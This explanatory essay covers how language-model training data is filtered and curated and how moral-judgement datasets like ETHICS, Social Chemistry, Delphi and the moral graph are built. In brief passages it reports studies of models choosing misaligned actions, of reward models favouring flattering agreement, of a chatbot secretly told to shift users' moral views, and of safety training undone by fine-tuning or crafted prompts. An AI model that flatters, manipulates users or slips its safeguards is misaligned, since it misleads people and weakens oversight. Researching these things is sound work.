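# Curated values datasets and the filtering of harmful training data

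## What is being chosen when training data is curated or filtered?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Developers train it by running trillions of tokens through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Nearly all of the model's knowledge, and much of its behavior, comes from this training text. Data curation means choosing the text, weighting it and adding to it. A filter removes documents, or parts of documents, before training.

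Developers have long removed spam and duplicates. They now also use curation to influence what a model treats as right or acceptable and what it can help with. To do this, they remove text they judge harmful and add values datasets, which are collections of judgements, rules, dialogues or documents used to teach models what is good or test them on it.

### One page on its way into a model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full record of what would happen to a single document, such as an article about suicide prevention on a hospital's website. The record is this full because the institute published its training data along with the models.

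The article enters through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from the archive and first applied crude rules. These removed spam and adult sites using a blocklist of web addresses, along with pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality, discarded the worst and upsampled the best, repeating them up to seven times to raise their share of the training mix. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, roughly one in eighty of the original number, though much of the removed material duplicated pages that were kept.

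Hardly any of this concerns harm, but it still favours some writing over other writing, so the hospital's article can be dropped even if nobody objects to what it says. A page scored as high quality if it resembled a set of sample texts that included chatbot conversations and simple explanations from a Reddit forum. The team chose the balance of topics by training many small models and keeping the proportions that did best on benchmarks, which increased the share of science and software.

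A page in the archive may not end up in a corpus either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers an endless maze of decoy text. Two crawls had captured 36 of these pages, but the researchers found only one in the matching parts of FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus built from Common Crawl.

All of that precedes pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus (for Olmo 3, up to 5.9 trillion tokens). Midtraining then continues text prediction for a shorter time on selected documents that are higher-quality or specialised. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Olmo 3's midtraining mix held 100 billion tokens. More than half were synthetic (written by models), including mathematics, code, questions with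 answers, and worked reasoning. The hospital's article could be used again at this stage, either unchanged or rewritten as a quiz.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and on preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Web pages matter little at this stage, and human labour matters more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as needing large amounts of data and computing power and post-training as highly labour-intensive, though synthetic data is reducing the labour needed.

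People can add or remove text at each of these stages, but in practice they have mostly left deliberate work on harm to the end. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining as relying on simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, for instance by web address or profanity. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fits that description fairly well. Its developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining corpus, and left filters for individual harms to future work. For safety, they trained a separate copy of the model on examples of the principles it should follow, then combined what it had learned with the skills of a second copy.

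### Learning values from evidence

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a reason to teach a system values through examples instead of writing them down. It considers a machine built to maximise the positive emotion it recognises in faces and voices. The plan that scores best under this rule is to manufacture enormous numbers of puppets with happy expressions. Programmers could forbid puppets, and then forbid drugging people, but after each patch the machine would still be maximising the same wrong quantity. Soares's alternative is value learning, in which a system acquires values from evidence about what people value instead of from a complete written rule. He compares this to recognising cats in videos, where writing a formal rule is close to hopeless but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples.

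Soares had hypothetical superintelligent machines in mind and left open what format a dataset for value learning would take. For language models the format is text, and the most explicit kind is a written judgement. For example, someone reads a short account of a man who lied to his sister about her diagnosis and records whether he did wrong. The resulting label doesn't identify which feature of the case led to the verdict. Soares illustrates the danger of this with an old parable about a program trained to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. The program did very well on the original photographs but poorly on new ones, because the tank photographs had been taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, and it had learned to distinguish them by brightness.

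Preferences between answers are less explicit. An annotator sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores new answers and so guides further training. But each pick depends on both what the annotator wants and what the annotator believes. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a man takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Similarly, an annotator who prefers a fluent false answer may care a great deal about truth but not know that the answer is false. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models built on subjective judgements can favour agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right.

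Ordinary text that describes conduct, such as novels, news reports and science fiction about robots, also seems to teach models how to behave, even though it carries no labels and nobody wrote it for that purpose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave one of them about 1% extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. On two-option questions about what an AI assistant would do, that model picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 45% for the model without the extra documents. On questions for which the team had generated no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%. A large gap remained after both models received identical post-training. Multiple-choice answers are a limited measure of behaviour, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that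 pretraining leaves a model with no behavioural tendencies.

### Annotators and agreement

Judgements and preferences come from annotators, the people who write, label or rank items for a dataset. Their work is fairly regimented. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models that grade answers favour their own, three annotators trained on written guidelines scored every answer. The researchers included deliberately spoiled answers as attention checks and removed anyone who repeatedly failed them. They also compared the annotators' labels on 210 random items with those of a more expert team. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time.

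That last figure is raw agreement, and it can flatter. If nearly every item deserves the label "no", two people who answer "no" out of habit will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45, or 90%. But one had marked only three articles and the other four, so chance agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.23. These counts mean that the two annotators marked only one article in common. The correction for chance also has critics, and *Play Favorites* reported raw agreement because chance-corrected statistics behave oddly when one label dominates.

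A high agreement score suggests that annotators share an understanding of the guidelines and can apply them consistently, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). A low score is harder to interpret. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and subjectivity in the task as possible causes, and warns against treating disagreement as mere noise.

Neither kind of score shows that a label is right. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators classified errors in scientific citations, reaching a kappa of 0.763 on one batch of 15 and 0.634 on another of 49. An expert then checked the labels on which they had agreed. The expert confirmed all of them in the second batch but only 83.3% in the first, which had the higher kappa. That works out to ten of twelve. Two wrong labels are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that two people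 can make the same mistake. An expert can at least check a citation against its source. There is no comparable reference for whether a man may lie to his sister about her diagnosis, so high agreement on that question may mean only that the annotators think alike.

### Classifiers and thresholds

Because a dataset of billions of pages is too large for people to read, developers can have them label a few hundred pages and use those labels to build or test a classifier. A classifier is a model that scores each document or token for how likely it is to be harmful or on a given topic. Developers remove text that scores above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of removed text that was harmful, and recall is the share of harmful text that was removed.

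Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had two specialists at Microsoft sort 491 web pages using a scheme that separates pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it. A hospital's article on suicide prevention discusses self-harm, while a page that romanticises suicide promotes it, but a blocklist containing the word "self-harm" could flag both. The specialists agreed fairly well (0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement). Measured against their labels, an automated labeller had a precision of 0.87 on pages that promote harm, meaning that 13 of every 100 pages it flagged were flagged wrongly, and a recall of 0.79, meaning that it missed 21 of every 100 pages it should have flagged. Both figures treat the specialists' labels as correct, so an error that both specialists made would not show up.

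Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) lowered it when their classifier was weak, accepting the loss of more harmless text to catch more of the target. One configuration of *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for cleaning post-training data, uses two thresholds. It accepts text that scores below 0.1 for toxicity, rejects text that scores above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a language model to be checked again.

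A classifier's respectable test scores can also be misleading, because severe documents are so rare in a whole corpus that false alarms may outnumber them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited 975 documents that its classifier had put in the most severe class and found that 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. Typical false alarms included source code and chemical safety data sheets.

### Why not fix the model afterwards?

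Developers have a reason to filter training data, even though filtering is blunt and post-training is partly meant to teach models to refuse. Later training can suppress a behaviour without erasing what the model learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. Anyone who can train the model further can remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred further training steps consistently undo existing protections of this sort. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall them. Rathi and Radford note that even when the developer keeps the parameters private, attackers can use carefully built prompts to draw out suppressed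 abilities.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to this picture because post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so there is no untouched core with a mask on top. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, but the practical finding still holds, since a change to the parameters can be real and still easy to reverse. The paper also points out that pretraining already reflects the norms and omissions of its corpus. This is a reason to attend to data, since even a developer who filters nothing has chosen what the model learns from.

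### Two meanings of "harmful"

A laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily and a racist rant on a forum might both be labeled "harmful" text, but for unrelated reasons. The protocol could give a model knowledge, meaning something it can state or do, though its flat journal prose would teach the model nothing bad. The rant contains no dangerous fact, but it might shift the model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered for knowledge by removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their closing proposal addresses both knowledge and propensity, because removing papers on how an AI might deceive or sabotage could leave models "less capable" of such acts and "less inclined" to them.

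The distinction matters in practice because O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which rests on a small set of documents, but much less well for propensities. It also affects which tool a developer should pick. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted their filtering methods into eight strategies, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and in-house safety policies. A range of these methods, tested on the same web pages, removed markedly different material, so a developer's choice of method also determines which harms count.

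Outsiders can rarely check what a developer chose. The reports for ten of the models in the survey, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, mentioned no filtering for harm. Google's report on its Gemma models said only that filtering was meant to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", a phrase broad enough to cover both insults and instructions for making nerve gas.

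## How are datasets of human moral judgements built?

A dataset of moral judgements pairs descriptions of conduct with verdicts such as "wrong" or "it's rude". Two collections from 2020 set the pattern for later ones. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which tests whether models can predict judgements that most people share. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gathered everyday rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined material from both with other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, and used it to train Delphi, a model that gives a verdict on any situation a user types in. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the work in 2025. Researchers still use the datasets as benchmarks, though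 the models of that period are obsolete.

### Finding the situations

Most of the more than 130,000 items in ETHICS are invented. Hendrycks and colleagues hired English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them pass a qualification test before writing scenarios. For most parts of the dataset, annotators wrote near-identical scenarios with different answers. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button that closes it. A model that had only learned to associate elevators with politeness would get one of the two wrong. This guards against models relying on accidental cues, like the cloudy sky in Soares's tank parable.

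About 11,000 longer scenarios came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. One post came from an unemployed engineer who had lied to friends and family about having a job. The engineer still dressed for work each morning, kissed their wife goodbye and spent eight hours in a public library, mostly applying for jobs.

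Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from existing text: titles of posts on the same forum and on another for confessions, headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and sentences from a collection of short everyday stories. In one of the titles, somebody wants to uninvite a friend, or perhaps an ex-friend, from a wedding for insulting the couple's marriage. The annotators saw only the title, while the forum's readers could judge from the full post.

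### Writing the verdict

Annotators who write scenarios for ETHICS usually supply the answers too. Each scenario and its answer follow a format based on one of five ideas in moral philosophy. The table shows the formats, how many votes an item needed to stay in the dataset, and the accuracy of ALBERT-xxlarge on a normal and a harder test set. ALBERT-xxlarge was the model with the best average in 2020.

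| Part | What annotators write | Votes needed to keep an item | Normal test | Hard test | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Good and bad reasons for treating someone differently, or for claiming to deserve something | 4 of 5 | 59.9% | 38.2% | 6.3% |
| Virtue | A scenario and the character trait it shows | 3 of 3 | 64.1% | 37.8% | 8.2% |
| Duty | Good and bad excuses for refusing a request, or real and false responsibilities of a role | 4 of 5 | 64.1% | 37.2% | 6.3% |
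| Utility | Scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are for the person in them | Majority of 7 | 81.9% | 67.4% | 50% |
| Commonsense morality | One act that is clearly wrong and one that is not | 4 of 5 (Reddit posts: 95% of votes) | 85.1% | 59.0% | 50% |

Chance is low for justice, virtue and duty because a model scores there only if it classifies a whole group of related items correctly.

In Social Chemistry, annotators read a situation and, instead of giving a verdict, write one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule joins a judgement to an action, and has to make sense without the situation and add a distinct idea. In the wedding example, one rule is that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend, and another is that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. An annotator, usually a different one, then labels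 each rule on 12 attributes, including how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal and how much social pressure surrounds it. The project collected 292,000 rules.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues released ValuePrism in 2023. They gave GPT-4 31,000 situations written by people, and it generated 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on them. For a lie told to spare a friend's feelings, the list can include both honesty and friendship without ranking them. Human annotators judged the entries to be of high quality 91% of the time, and people preferred the lists of a smaller model trained on the dataset to GPT-4's own. This method records competing considerations with little human labour, but GPT-4 makes the first selection of what to include, and people only check it.

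### What happens when people disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted unambiguous answers, so they avoided topics such as mercy killing and had other annotators relabel the examples the first ones wrote. For most parts of the dataset, they kept an item if at least four of five annotators agreed. This check is useful but fairly loose, because at least four of five coin flips would match 37.5% of the time, so some contested items probably got through.

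Reddit posts had to pass a nominally stricter test, with at least 100 votes and 95% or more for the same verdict. The researchers counted votes by adding up the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict. Many votes were therefore upvotes on someone else's opinion, and one popular comment could supply most of the total. The post about the engineer in the library passed with the label "clearly in the wrong", which doesn't record any sympathy readers felt.

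*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, also excludes items on which annotators split. This makes scoring easy, but the score then measures only how well a model predicts judgements on which people already agree. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 posts on which readers were split, such as one about accepting a promotion without consulting a girlfriend. They tested whether models were less certain about these than about settled cases. Three models scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

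In Social Chemistry, a single situation can have conflicting rules. Annotators record a rule's judgement as written, even if they disagree with it, and then estimate what share of people would accept it, from under 1% to over 90%. These estimates are guesses about public opinion, and most rules received only one. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reused the situations from "Am I the Asshole?" and found that many had few rules, and that most of these had rules on only one side. Its researchers created rules for the missing side by replacing judgement words with their opposites.

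### Holding back a test

A model can score well by memorising its training items, so builders set some items aside for testing. Forbes and colleagues split their data by situation, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so that all the rules about one situation stayed in the same set. Models trained on this data could write relevant rules for new situations. Human judges gave the best model, T5, 2.78 out of 3 for relevance, against 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models did much worse at producing a rule with a requested level of public agreement.

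ETHICS also removes easy items from its hard test. The researchers trained two small models on 80% of the candidate items and measured their errors on the other 20%, then repeated this five times with different splits. The items with the largest errors became the hard test. A sample of the rest went through another consensus check and became the normal test.

ALBERT-xxlarge averaged 71.0% on the normal test but 47.9% on the hard one. BERT-base, an older model, fell from 86.5% to 48.7% on commonsense morality, which is worse than chance. Part of that fall occurred because one of the two filtering models was a compressed version of BERT, so the hard test contains the sort of examples that BERT gets wrong. The normal scores are also slightly inflated, because the team used the normal test to choose training settings. Still, the models clearly relied on irrelevant cues. BERT-base gave a 55% probability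 that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to get sterilised to improve the gene pool, and 46% when the name was "Ruth".

### From rules of thumb to Delphi

To build the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues rewrote existing items into a common format and kept the labels from the source datasets. About 87% of its 1.7 million examples derive from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, so it contains fewer separate opinions than examples. For example, the rule that it is reasonable to withdraw a wedding invitation from a former friend can become a bare action, a question about the action, and versions of both that mention the insult to the marriage. It can also become a claim for the model to accept and, with the judgement word reversed, a claim to reject. The fields that Jiang and colleagues list for this conversion do not include the estimate of how many people would agree.

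Delphi started from a language model with 11 billion parameters. Its headline accuracy of 92.8% matches the average of two human evaluations, in which three annotators voted on whether each written answer was plausible. The 60.2% reported for OpenAI's GPT-3 matches the average of two automatic scores, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the human measure with 30 examples in its prompt. On free-form questions, Delphi's accuracy was 80.4% when it had to separate good, optional and bad actions, and 93.5% when good and optional counted as one class.

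Delphi could adjust its judgements to context. It rated ignoring a friend's phone call "rude", but ignoring a friend's call after a fight "ok". On 259 hand-written variations like these, Delphi scored 88.7% and GPT-3 at most 75.4%. But Delphi could also fail badly. It rated practising drums acceptable at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and rated genocide "okay" if it creates jobs.

### Does a description of opinion become a verdict?

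Delphi's critics objected mainly to its use of collected judgements to answer new moral questions, rather than to its error rate. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) grant that a representative collection of judgements could help to describe what people believe. But when a model trained on that collection answers a new question with "It's wrong", the answer is a statement about how someone ought to act, whatever the model's builders intended. Conflicting judgements are valuable in a description of opinion, but a model that returns one answer has to suppress the conflict. Talat and colleagues add that people form and revise their ethics by arguing, so an average of their opinions at one moment cannot replace the argument. The moral graph, a later design that records which values people consider wiser than others, is meant to capture some of that revision.

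In their critique, Talat and colleagues incorrectly say that a majority vote of three annotators produced the Norm Bank's labels. The revised Delphi paper describes such a vote only for evaluation. Their objection still holds because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, training pushes the model towards the dominant answer.

Talat and colleagues also think the items are too short to judge. A phrase like "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't describe a particular person or event. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The same objection applies to ETHICS, which labels "I broke into a building" as wrong on the assumption that the text contains everything relevant, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that the speaker might be a firefighter on a rescue.

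In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi models people's moral views and does not prescribe them. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has polled thousands of people on their moral views since 1981 and reported the dominant answers by country. Few would accuse the survey of imposing those answers. The researchers also argue that no model trained on a large corpus with many annotators can represent every viewpoint at once.

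The survey comparison seems weak because a survey reports percentages for a named population, while Delphi prints "It's wrong" with neither. An answer such as "most of our American annotators would call this rude" would fit the defence much better.

The team's own corrections make it harder to read Delphi as purely descriptive. They tested it on 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each combined with 213 social groups, and it failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. They then collected new labels for about 78,000 questions that users had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and retrained the model, which cut the failures to 0.68%. The repair was sensible, but builders who correct a description when it conflicts with human rights are deciding what the model ought to say. Jiang and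 colleagues accept that their approach makes some allowance for this.

They have a better answer on context, because a user can add details and Delphi's verdict often changes accordingly. But the user still has to know which details matter.

### Wrong labels

In the documentation for ETHICS, the answer to a question about errors and noise is "Unknown". The closest the paper comes to an audit is a test in which ten annotators from India relabelled each short commonsense item in the test set. Their majority verdict matched the dataset's label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and misunderstandings, and a small fraction from cultural differences. The test does not show how many are instead errors in the original labels, and it would miss any error that both groups of annotators made.

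The labels in the hard test are particularly suspect. Two models can fail to predict an item's label because the item is difficult or because the label is wrong, so selecting the items with the largest errors will tend to gather mislabelled ones too. The paper describes the additional consensus check only for the normal test.

Some labels are reasonable but are not moral judgements. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Social Chemistry's annotators marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms, advice or plain facts of life, so labels like this could be identified. Forbes and colleagues trained on all of the categories, but suggested that later users might filter by them.

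### Moral judgements without human labels

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's poor scores as evidence that models learn little about morality from ordinary text and need explicit teaching. More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters label moral claims as true or false, with no human labels to learn from.

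Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It starts with a few items labelled at random, then repeatedly proposes a label for a new item or revises an old one. Each set of labels gets a score, roughly:

score = sum over items of log P(label | item, all other labelled items) − penalty for contradictions

The first term is high when the model can easily predict each label from all the others. The penalty applies when, for example, the labels rank A as more pleasant than B and also B as more pleasant than A. The search accepts changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. The researchers can then train the model further on the labels it produced.

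On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had been only slightly better than chance when asked directly. On commonsense morality from ETHICS, Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96%. For most tasks, training the models further on their own labels worked about as well as training them on human labels. On the Delphi project's human rights test, the error rate was 4.1%, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models asked directly and 10% for their chatbot versions.

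These gains were uneven. Mistral-7B's accuracy at picking the more pleasant of two situations rose only from 49% to 60%. The method also depends on the model already representing the concept clearly. Both datasets had been public for years, so some of the success could come from memorized test items or the Reddit posts behind them. That would weaken the evidence for a general moral sense, though the answers would still have come from pretraining.

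If the result holds up, collecting more uncontroversial moral judgements will teach a pretrained model little. They would still be useful for measuring ethical knowledge, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS. Measurement still requires human labels, because a set of labels can be consistent and still wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues needed human answers to show that their labels were not wrong. Even then, the scores measure what a model knows about ethics rather than how it tends to act, so a model that labels lying as wrong may still lie.

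New human judgements probably add most where a search for coherent labels has little information to draw on. One example is the contested cases that ETHICS excluded, where a single consistent set of labels would hide the disagreement. Another is norms that are scarce in the pretraining text, which collections such as the Chinese rule corpus C-VARC could help to supply.

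## Can a dataset collect wisdom instead of average opinion?

ETHICS left out most cases on which people disagreed, while Social Chemistry recorded the disagreement. Neither assessed whether some answers were better thought out than others. Suppose a mother of three teenagers and a student with no children both say how to handle a boy who won't do his homework. Counting votes gives their answers equal weight, even if the mother once held the student's view and gave it up after trying it.

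Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect wisdom instead of average opinion. In their method, moral graph elicitation, people say what they value and then judge which changes from one value to another make a person wiser. They object to averaging because people live in different circumstances and learn over time, so an average would capture "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

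### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he ignores his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

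People tend to start with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer then asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when the participant lived by it, or about someone they admire. These questions are meant to identify what the person paid attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of these considerations, provided that attending to them is part of living well and not only a means to an end. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, checking that it is open is only a means to an end, but considering whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects what they care about in the friendship.

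The result goes onto a values card, which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine interest, chances to guide users towards their passions, and moments when their eyes light up. A text chatbot can't observe the last of these, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a person may not suit a model. GPT-4 also merges cards that direct attention to the same things, so many people can share one card.

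### Drawing the arrows

GPT-4 next looks for pairs of cards that could be better and worse versions of the same concern, and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other. In the story that links discipline to curiosity, the narrator used to rely on routines and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that took no discipline. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each one became wiser.

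The researchers call card B wiser than card A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, for instance because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it against something else that matters. When a majority of participants accept the change, the researchers draw an arrow from A to B and label it with the context. The cards and arrows form a directed graph called the moral graph.

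Participants agreed on an arrow from discipline to curiosity for situations where motivation is the problem, since both cards are about gaining a sense of achievement. They agreed on no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Moving between those two would mean starting to care about something else, which doesn't count as a gain in wisdom.

To find the leading cards, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. A card's score depends on how many cards point to it and on how high those cards score themselves. In a simplified form:

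score of a card = 1 + 0.85 × (sum, over the cards that point to it, of each one's score ÷ the number of arrows leaving it)

The usual setting is 0.85. Suppose the homework question has four cards: Discipline, Curiosity and two invented ones, Rewards and Finding the Obstacle (asking what makes the homework hard for him). Suppose also that majorities accept three changes: from Discipline to Curiosity, from Rewards to Curiosity, and from Curiosity to Finding the Obstacle.

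| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rewards | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) | 2.70 |
| Finding the Obstacle | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 2.70 | 3.30 |

Curiosity would win if we only counted arrows, but Finding the Obstacle ranks first under PageRank because it improves on a card that already improves on two others. Nobody had to compare it with Discipline directly. The method assumes that improvements carry through a chain of cards, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research for chains longer than one step.

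The example also shows that one story can change the ranking. If the majority had reversed the last arrow, Curiosity would score 3.55 and Finding the Obstacle would drop from first place to joint last.

### What 500 Americans produced

The trial recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of them arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

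The graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point, so that no card in it is the wisest. The researchers ignored those arrows when they ranked the cards. They present the near-absence of cycles as a sign that people's judgements were coherent, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three cards joined in a triangle by randomly directed arrows form a cycle only one time in four, and longer loops do so even less often. A graph with so few arrows per card would contain few cycles even if the participants had answered arbitrarily.

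About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Each participant also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their card was placed fairly. An appendix to the paper describes this result as people endorsing the wiser card over their own, which is a stronger claim than a question about fairness can support. The method also scored higher on every relevant survey question than two comparison exercises, in which 300 people each voted on one another's statements. An earlier exercise of that type produced principles such as "The AI should be fun", which gives a model little guidance.

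The best evidence that the graph measures something other than popularity comes from the abortion question. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those interviews. As more participants added judgements, the card rose to the top on PageRank but slipped slightly on direct votes. The method is supposed to produce this pattern, and it did so without anyone naming the experts in advance. Still, this is one card from about 13 conversations, and personal experience is only a rough stand-in for wisdom.

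Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards carry over to new situations. Participants picked a card as wise to apply to their own question 38.3% of the time when it was written for a different question, and 38.2% of the time when it was written for the same one. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise. It could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to fit almost any question.

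### Who decides what counts as wiser?

The moral graph still relies on majority voting, though people vote on changes between values instead of on the values themselves. They vote after reading a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The astronomy story favors curiosity, since discipline leaves its narrator exhausted and curiosity brings joy. It would be just as easy to write about a man who chased every new interest, finished nothing, and then found satisfaction in an hour of practice each morning. If readers approved of both stories, the arrow's direction would depend only on which one the model wrote.

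Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants, and suggest using real changes of mind from users' conversations instead. A simpler check would be to show participants the same two cards but reverse the direction of the story for some of them.

There is some reason to expect chatbots to affect their users' moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still there two weeks later, and participants found this chatbot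 no more or less convincing than a neutral one.

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. A chatbot instructed to persuade is also a stronger influence than a short story. But the result matters for the interviews as well as the stories, because GPT-4 also conducts the interviews.

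The definition of a value also shapes what people can contribute. One participant began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. GPT-4 asked her some questions about her own life and then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. GPT-4 told her that the card would not guide the chatbot's conversations with everyone, even though the graph is meant to shape a shared model. The winning card in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

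Klingefjord and colleagues count this as progress from ideology to underlying values. It may be, but the participant had made a claim about what is true for everybody, and the card could only record what she attends to. Someone who thinks it is wiser to obey a commandment than to consult one's conscience will find that view hard to enter in this format. A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), compares such formats to a grammar, which limits how people can express values but not which values they can hold. The "Religious Adherence" case suggests that the format also excludes some values.

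All the participants were also American. The researchers found agreement across US political parties, but say they don't yet know how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

### The promised dataset and model

The 2024 paper did not go as far as training a model. Klingefjord sought funding for that step in the grant proposal *Wise AI*, promising an open model, a "wisdom alignment dataset" and an academic paper within four to six months. The model and data did appear, but the Meaning Alignment Institute released the model without an accompanying paper. The model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The institute's *wise-llama* repository lists two training datasets, wise-data and wise-data-preferences.

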